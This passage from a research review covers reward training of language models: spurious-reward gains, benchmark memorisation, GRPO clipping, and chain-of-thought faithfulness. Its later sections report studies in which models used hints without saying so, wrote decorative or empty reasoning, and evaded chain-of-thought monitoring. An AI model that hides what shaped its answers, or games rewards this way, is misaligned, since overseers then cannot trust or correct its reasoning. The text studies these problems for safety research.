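Part of the explanation is that 49.4% understates what Qwen2.5-Math-7B can do. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by the same team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the model's MATH500 score by 19.4 points over the default prompt, without any training. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that the official chat format sharply lowers the scores of Qwen base models, which were not trained on dialogue in that format. Much of the apparent gain from reward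 training only restored the score the model gets without the format.

Before training with random rewards, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH500 responses and, because it couldn't run the code, predicted the output itself. These responses were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without code. Under random rewards, the share with code rose to over 90%. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the improvement came from problems where the model switched from plain language to code.

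Shao and colleagues tested whether code helped cause the higher scores. When they made the model begin each response by stating that it would use Python, its accuracy rose to 64.4% without training. The same opening lowered the accuracy of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%, so the habit only helps a model that is good at it. The format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B when only responses without Python could earn it. But the reward for wrong answers still raised scores on MATH500 under the same restriction, so code can't be the only habit involved, and less repetition may also help.

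Correct rewards seem to have done more than random ones. They also made the model use code more often at first, but it then used code less as it got better at solving problems in plain language.

### Remembered answers

Wu and colleagues checked whether models had memorised test problems by giving them only the first part of each problem and letting them continue. One MATH500 problem asks how many integers n greater than 1 make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power. Qwen2.5-7B was given only the opening words, which don't mention 2²⁴, and it wrote the rest of the question exactly, then gave the correct answer, 7.

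The table shows how often two models completed a problem word for word from its first 60%.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC, an American school competition | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems, but to only 2% of those from LiveMathBench. Its training data almost certainly included many MATH500 problems with their solutions. This may explain why, in Hochlehnert and colleagues' retests, two reward-trained versions of this model improved on MATH500 and AIME 2024 but not on AIME 2025.

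Wu and colleagues then repeated the reward training on problems that the model can't have seen. A program generated arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 operations on whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. The answers were long decimals that the model would almost never match exactly, so the correct reward gave partial credit:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b|/|b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b is the true one. (The formula also adds a tiny constant to |b| to avoid dividing by zero.) With this reward, the model's average score on held-out problems rose steadily until it passed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave unstable training and at most marginal gains, which largely disappeared with 10 operations. Rewarding errors made performance collapse.

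These results rule out the idea that Qwen is so good at mathematics that any training improves it. They are weaker evidence that memory alone explains the MATH500 gain, because long decimal arithmetic differs from competition problems in other ways. For example, writing a program to compute 8586.00036544592 is little help to a model that can't run its code.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of memorization in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. As training on wrong rewards continued, the model became more certain of the answers to MATH500 problems (its perplexity on them fell) but worse at predicting the full text (its perplexity rose). In Llama and OLMo models, perplexity rose on both.

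Yan and colleagues also copied internal activity from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, to see where this restored the trained model's right answers. Copying from the feed-forward parts of the layers, which earlier research links to stored facts, worked much better than copying from the attention parts. It worked well up to layer 20 but stopped working at layer 21. They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger recall of a stored answer and that later layers adapt to it. They could raise or lower accuracy on the contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in the feed-forward parts.

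This is good evidence that a small part of the network controls much of the gain. It is less clear that this part works by recall. Yan and colleagues treated every question that went from wrong to right during training as a leaked one, so their method could also have found the neurons behind a change of habit. Their choice of tests also leaves room for doubt about recall. They picked MATH500 and Minerva because scores on these rose most under spurious rewards, but in Wu and colleagues' audit the model could complete almost none of the Minerva problems. Scores also rose slightly on LiveMathBench, where the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. Yan and colleagues attribute that smaller gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

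### How noise can push in one direction

A model can score higher by using memorized answers or useful habits more often, but that doesn't explain how random rewards would lead it to do so. When rewards are random, every response has an average advantage of zero, so the updates that make a response more likely should cancel those that make it less likely. Shao and colleagues found an exception, which they traced to GRPO's clipping term.

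With the usual limit of 20%, once a token's probability has risen by more than that since the model wrote the rollout, clipping blocks further upward pushes but still allows downward ones. The reverse holds after a fall of more than 20%, so clipping pulls probabilities back towards their old values. In an example from Wu and colleagues, a token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit applies to it, or to any token with a probability above 1/1.2 (about 0.83), so the average push on these tokens is upward. Over many updates, the model's most likely choices would become more likely still, including the opening of a Python program or a memorised answer.

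To test this, Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways, such as making only one update per batch. The run with clipping gained about 21 points, while the runs without it showed no robust gain in 650 steps. But when they repeated the unclipped training with other random seeds, some runs improved and others got worse.

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result with the same model and settings. Accuracy often rose in their unclipped runs and could fall in their clipped ones. Clipping was active on at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

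That calculation weakens the clipping account less than the sizes of the two terms alone suggest, because it ignores their direction. Under random rewards, the larger term has no preferred direction, so its effect grows only in proportion to √n over n updates, while the effect of a consistent push grows in proportion to n. A consistent push one-seventeenth the size would match the cumulative effect of the random ones after about 17², or roughly 300, updates. The improvement in unclipped runs is a better objection, because it shows that a model can gain without clipping.

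Chen and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how varied the model's output is, fell during training with clipping, as the sharpening account predicts, and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so greater certainty can't explain the higher scores.

One proposed explanation is that random rewards do less damage to accurate models. This may explain why training is steadier for those models, but it doesn't explain why their accuracy rises. The damage is the total advantage that right responses lose, on average, when random rewards replace correct ones. If n of the G responses in a group are right, the loss is n(G − n)/G. In a group of 16, that is 4 when 8 are right and 1.75 when 14 are, but it is also 1.75 when only 2 are. The loss equals all the advantage that correct rewards would have given the right responses, so random rewards push those responses neither up nor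 down on average, however accurate the model is.

They support the explanation with a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on a larger model's solutions. Random rewards without clipping raised its MATH500 accuracy from 65.6% to 76.6% in 100 steps, before training became unstable and accuracy collapsed. This shows that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. But Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 84.9% on the same test for a distilled model less than a fifth the size, so the 65.6% probably reflects a limit on response length or a formatting problem. Like Qwen, the Llama model may have had an easy improvement available.

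Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that results with random rewards depend on luck, as they should if the rewards push the model in no consistent direction. GRPO with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B under one random seed and made it worse under another. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, two algorithms that follow the true policy gradient more closely. In a toy problem with two equally good options, GRPO drifted towards whichever was more likely at the start, as expected under the clipping account.

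The two-strategy model suggests why luck can matter so much. With random advantages, the log-odds of careful work don't change on average, but the typical size of a single change is proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of careful work. This factor is 0.5 when p is 0.5 and only 0.1 when p is 0.99, so the log-odds change quickly while the two strategies are about equally likely and slowly once one dominates. Similarly, when Shao and colleagues varied the chance of a reward, accuracy fluctuated for a while, rose, and then stayed high. A small bias from clipping could make the better strategy dominate more often, provided it is already the more likely one.

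### Why the same noise helps one model and not another

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, studied how the effect develops as a model learns. They took saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from pretraining and mid-training and trained each for 500 steps on newly generated arithmetic word problems, with either correct or random rewards. They describe three stages:

- **Dormant.** After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither reward helped. The average gains were 0.4 points with correct rewards and 0.5 with random ones.
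- **Receptive.** At the end of pretraining, after 3,896 billion tokens, correct rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points. Random rewards added 4.3.
- **Autodidactic**, or self-taught. Another 5 billion tokens into mid-training, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points.

Memorised answers can't explain gains on newly generated problems, although the model may well have seen many problems of the same type. The third stage is also much less stable than its name suggests. Four of the eight runs with random rewards ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the other four must have averaged between 8% and 17%, about where they started. Across 12 versions from mid-training, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain of 26.8, and the gain exceeded 10 points in only three. Given this variation, it is less surprising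 that Shao and colleagues found no benefit for the finished OLMo 2 models.

The later version was more accurate to begin with, so its own rollouts contained more right answers that a coin flip could reward. To remove this difference, Mao and colleagues trained the version from the end of pretraining and the one from early mid-training on the same sets of saved rollouts with the same random rewards, 16 times for each combination.

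| Rollouts written by | Version trained | Accuracy before | Best of 16 runs | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from both sets, so the quality of the rollouts can't be the whole explanation. But the rise to 80.0% happened in a single run. The 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, or 72 in total, and that run accounts for 66.5 of them. The other 15 averaged a gain of about 0.4 points.

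Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. In one condition, the prompt kept an instruction to solve the maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a final line. In the other, the whole prompt was random. They started from a version of the model saved 50 billion tokens into mid-training, which scored 20.5% on real problems, and trained it with 32 seeds in each condition. The best run with the instruction reached 68.5%, while no run without it scored above 23%. They found the same contrast in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Neither condition contained a problem to solve, so the model can't have learned any arithmetic from the questions. It may have settled into a better way of responding to the instruction, such as writing out steps and stating the answer clearly, and Mao and colleagues allow for this possibility.

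The 68.5% figure is again the best of many runs, and identifying the best run requires knowing the right answers. Random rewards contain no information about correctness, but choosing a run by its test score introduces some. The comparison between the two conditions is less biased than the figure itself, because the best run in each was chosen from 32.

Mao and colleagues use *reachability* to mean how far training can raise a model's performance from its current state, given limits on the method, the information and the amount of training. Models with the same score can differ widely in reachability. Two OLMo versions that both started at 3.5% reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards. Reachability describes which models respond to training, but not what changes inside them.

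### Which explanation fits which result

Memorised problems, an unsuitable prompt format and the model's habit of writing code probably all contribute to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 21.4-point gain on MATH500, but the experiments don't show how much each adds. Memorisation is a poor explanation for the gains on Minerva and can't explain those on Mao and colleagues' new problems. The most likely explanation for the gains on the new problems is that the model could already do the arithmetic but seldom responded in a way that used it, and some training runs happened to fix this. Clipping can push such runs towards responses the model already tends to give, but it isn't necessary, because scores also rose without it.

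Correct rewards may do more than bring out old habits. At the end of OLMo-2's pretraining, they added 75 points more than random rewards did, and on Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady improvement. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, the difference between correct and random rewards was less than 8 points. Readers can't distinguish these cases when a study reports only the gain from its own reward.

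*Spurious Rewards* recommends using random or other spurious rewards as a control, and testing on several model families. The control run should use the same algorithm, data and number of steps as the main run, since clipping and prompts both affect the result. For a fair comparison, the model's score before training should be measured with the prompt that works best for it. Testing on problems generated after the model's release is a better way to rule out memorised answers than an audit, because asking the model to complete problems word for word reveals only exact copies. Both the main and control runs should be repeated with several seeds and the results averaged. With random rewards on the early mid-training version of OLMo-2, a single run would have been about equally likely to show a gain of more than 45 points or almost no gain.

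## Does the model use the steps it writes?

A right answer earns the same outcome reward whether or not the written steps produced it. A model that has memorised 9 as the answer to the apple problem can earn the full reward with sound, vague or irrelevant steps.

Written steps gain an advantage when they make a right answer more likely. In the two-strategy model, the slope was proportional to the 60-point gap in success rate between careful work and guessing. If relying on the steps raised a model's accuracy only from 90% to 92%, the slope would be one-thirtieth as large. Outcome rewards should therefore teach a model to rely on its steps for problems it can't solve otherwise, and have little effect on whether it relies on them for other problems.

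### Causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this with two measures. Causal importance is how much the model's answer depends on the chain of thought. The researchers cut the chain after each token, make the model answer at once, and record the probability it gives to the answer it reached after the full chain. For a chain of T tokens, the score is

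CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where pₖ is that probability after the first k tokens and p_T is the probability after all of them. JS, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two probabilities are. If H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), then

JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2

This is 0 when the probabilities are equal and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose a four-step chain is cut after each step instead of each token, and the probability of the final answer is 0.1 after the first step, 0.1 after the second, 0.5 after the third and 0.9 after the fourth. The divergences from 0.9 are 0.53, 0.53, 0.15 and 0, so the score, which is their average, is 0.30. If the probabilities were 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, the score would be 0.004, because the model already gave the final answer a high probability after the first step.

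The average covers the whole chain, so long stretches of checking lower it. A model that jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 a tenth of the way through and then only confirms its answer scores about 0.05, even though it needed that first tenth.

Sufficiency is whether a reader could reach the answer from the steps alone. A program deletes the answer from the chain, and a second language model, GPT-4o mini, follows the remaining steps twice, once with the question and once without it. The chain scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. For the apple problem, "subtract 20 from 23, then add 6" would pass, but "subtract what they used, then add what they bought" would fail because the numbers appear only in the question.

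### Forty tasks

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 40 kinds of Reasoning Gym problem, one at a time. Causal importance fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. Both splits are nearly even, as one would expect if the reward mostly pushed neither measure up or down. Tasks that started with high scores tended to keep them. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

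Some of the chains had almost no content. On small sudoku puzzles, the trained model wrote that it would make each row, column and block contain every digit once, then gave its answer. On another number puzzle, a trained Llama model's chain shrank to the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

To test whether the steps had helped, the researchers trained further copies that had to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the copies that wrote steps were about 5 points less accurate on average than the copies that didn't. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. This result helps support the two measures because it doesn't depend on cutting chains or on a second model's reading of them.

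The same training on the hardest level of MATH raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. But a chain can score well on both measures and still be wrong. One problem was to find the area between the graphs of y = |x| and y = 3 − |x|, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model described a triangle with corners in the wrong places, and that triangle happens to have the same area.

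These models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters and 1,024 tokens for their reasoning, and many of the tasks turned out not to need written steps. The results show that a model trained with outcome rewards can write steps it doesn't use, but they don't show how often this happens in large reasoning models.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B. They gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, where most questions call for recall, and GPQA-Diamond, which covers graduate-level science. At many points in each chain, they tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways. They trained a probe on the model's internal activity, made the model answer on the spot, and asked another language model whether the text so far had settled on an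 answer.

On MMLU, the easier test, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start, long before the text revealed a choice. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started much lower. They improved together for R1, but for GPT-OSS the text lagged somewhat behind. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, so most of the text written on MMLU was unnecessary for the answer.

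How hard a question is depends on the model. When Boppana and colleagues gave the MMLU questions to smaller models distilled from R1, they could decode the answer with probes only later in the chain. They also found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction shifted a lot. This suggests that these moments usually accompany real uncertainty, although they didn't consistently coincide with the shifts.

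A chain of thought can also mix steps that affect the final answer with steps that don't. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) scored each step by slightly changing its numbers and measuring how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those earlier steps changed too, then averaged the sizes of the two effects. If changing a step moves the probability from 0.90 to 0.86 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.20 in the second, the step scores 0.07.

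They call steps that score 0.005 or less decorative. In a later version of the paper covering 2026 models, these made up nearly 60% of the steps that Qwen3.6-35B wrote on MATH problems and about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6, which has over a trillion parameters. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps mostly preserved the accuracy of a 120-billion-parameter model. Some self-checks were also decorative. In one case, the researchers altered the earlier numbers, and the model gave the resulting wrong answer even though its chain contained a correct check.

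These percentages probably overstate how much of the written reasoning is useless on harder problems, since most MATH problems are easy for strong models. Changing numbers also can't test whether a model uses a step that sets out a plan in words.

At the other extreme, models can't do some tasks at all without writing out steps. In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026), models tracked four boxes through a series of swaps and wrote down the full order after each one. Without written steps, every capable model was at chance, with about 4% correct. The researchers then put an error into one written order and checked whether the model's continuation and answer followed it. Larger models followed their written steps more, and this didn't depend on their later training. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also injects errors into written steps and links the steps' causal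 role to the difficulty of the task.

The box-tracking result fits the proof that a network with a fixed number of layers must write more steps as some problems get longer. It also suggests that the task and the size of the network affect how much a model relies on its steps at least as much as reward training does. The same model can need its written steps to solve hard problems even if it doesn't need them for easy ones.

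### Hints that go unmentioned

A chain of thought can contain necessary steps and still leave out something that influenced the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested for such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions and examining the cases where a hint changed the answer. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Training with outcome rewards made models mention hints modestly more often, but the improvement levelled off. When reinforcement taught models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. An outcome reward reinforces the use of such a hint whether or not the model mentions it.

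Young repeated the test on 12 open models, using hints that pointed to wrong answers. In the 10,276 cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, the share that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size was a poor predictor of this share. The kind of hint mattered more. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as the model's own earlier answer.

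DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here, almost twice its earlier result. Young suggests several possible reasons, including more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and changes to the model. The grading method also has a large effect. A second method, which first searched for key phrases, gave R1 94.8% and raised Qwen3.5-27B from 68.3% to 98.9%. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly, and even the ranking of models within one study depends on the grader.

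A post on the forum LessWrong, *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, extends the test to newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, and several GPT and Gemini models. The models acknowledged wrong hints more reliably than correct ones. With a correct hint, though, a model may have worked out the answer itself and have nothing to acknowledge. Developers show only a summary of these models' reasoning, so the summary may also have left out an acknowledgment.

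In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) followed two small models through 800 steps of GRPO. A second language model read each chain of thought and judged whether a hint had influenced the answer. The score was the share of influenced answers the second model caught, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly cleared. Training on maths raised the score by as much as 0.11 in the first 300 steps, but over the next 500 it fell 0.04 below that peak. Training on instructions with checkable requirements gave a larger early gain of 0.17.

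A higher score didn't necessarily mean that the models relied more on their steps. As scores rose, the models' attention to the prompt increased, while attention from the answer to the chain of steps tended to fall. In the larger model, however, the scores correlated with the results of a more direct test, in which the researchers changed the end of the chain and checked whether the answer changed.

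Xiong and colleagues also found lower scores on harder test questions, which seems to contradict the idea that hard problems make the steps necessary. This is probably because a simple hint lets the model skip the hard work. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested clues that took work to understand. One gave the answer as the length of a Latin phrase plus 4,002. In 21,272 runs where models couldn't use the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the model plausibly hid both the clue and the steps for working it out. Models often didn't mention simple clues. The relevant difficulty is that of the particular reasoning one hopes to see, since a hard question with an easy hint may require very little reasoning.

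*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a test is too strict if it counts any reasoning that omits a hint as unfaithful, since no short text can describe everything a network computes. This is a fair point about the other steps, which may still have contributed to the answer, but the omission would mislead a reader who needs to know about the hint.

### Training a model to use its steps

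Yu and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a little supervised fine-tuning before reward training, on eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero. The models trained on the steps of solutions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, but not on the final answers. Without this fine-tuning, causal importance ended near 0.05 and sufficiency below 0.1. With 64 examples, they reached about 0.4 and 0.65. Accuracy also improved, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Apparently, the models had lacked a way of working through these problems that the reward could strengthen.

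The second remedy added causal importance or sufficiency to the reward. Either addition generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into its chain, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. But a chain can affect the answer without making sense. When asked how many swaps would make a string of zeros and ones alternate, a model rewarded for causal importance wrote two lists of unexplained numbers and answered 557.

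A similar reward did not help in Mendi and Bent's *Why2Speak* (2026), which trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide whether to speak or stay silent. The model received a reward of 1 for a right decision, or 1.3 if cutting its chain of thought short would also have changed that decision.

Mendi and Bent think that the bonus rewarded the wrong kind of dependence. A model can earn it by depending on having some text in the reasoning section, whatever that text contains. Before training, cutting the reasoning in half changed 27.7% of the model's decisions, and replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%. So disturbing the format was enough to change many decisions, probably because it pushed the model towards how it behaves without reasoning, which is to speak up almost every time. The 12.6-point difference measures how much the content of the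 first half mattered. After training with the bonus, this difference was between 6.3 and 11.0 points in three runs. With a reward for accuracy alone, it ranged from −7.0 to 11.0.

Weak training may also have contributed. In the original setup, about 15 of every 16 groups contained only rollouts with the same reward, so those groups provided no training signal for GRPO.

The causal importance reward used by Yu and colleagues has the same weakness, because it also relies on cutting the chain without a filler control. Their result is still more convincing than that reward alone would suggest, because sufficiency also rose, and it is measured without cutting the chain. A direct test would repeat their training with a reward that subtracts the effect of filler.

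Other attempts to train for both correctness and faithfulness have run into difficulty. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), adding a faithfulness reward to a correctness reward did not improve correctness. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that reward training often made the reasoning of models that handle images and text less faithful. When the researchers rewarded only right answers with a consistent chain, training collapsed onto shortcuts. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns more generally that rewarding the written steps can make them a less faithful record of how the model reached its answer.

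Training a model on more faithful chains of thought may work better than rewarding it for finding them. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared reinforcement alone with a method that rewrites the model's chains to be more faithful and trains on the results, using the same measure of success for both. The rewriting method reached a score in two hours that reinforcement took more than ten hours to match, and its benefits generalised better. Reinforcement also lengthened the average chain from 137 words to 187, while the average after rewriting was 133.
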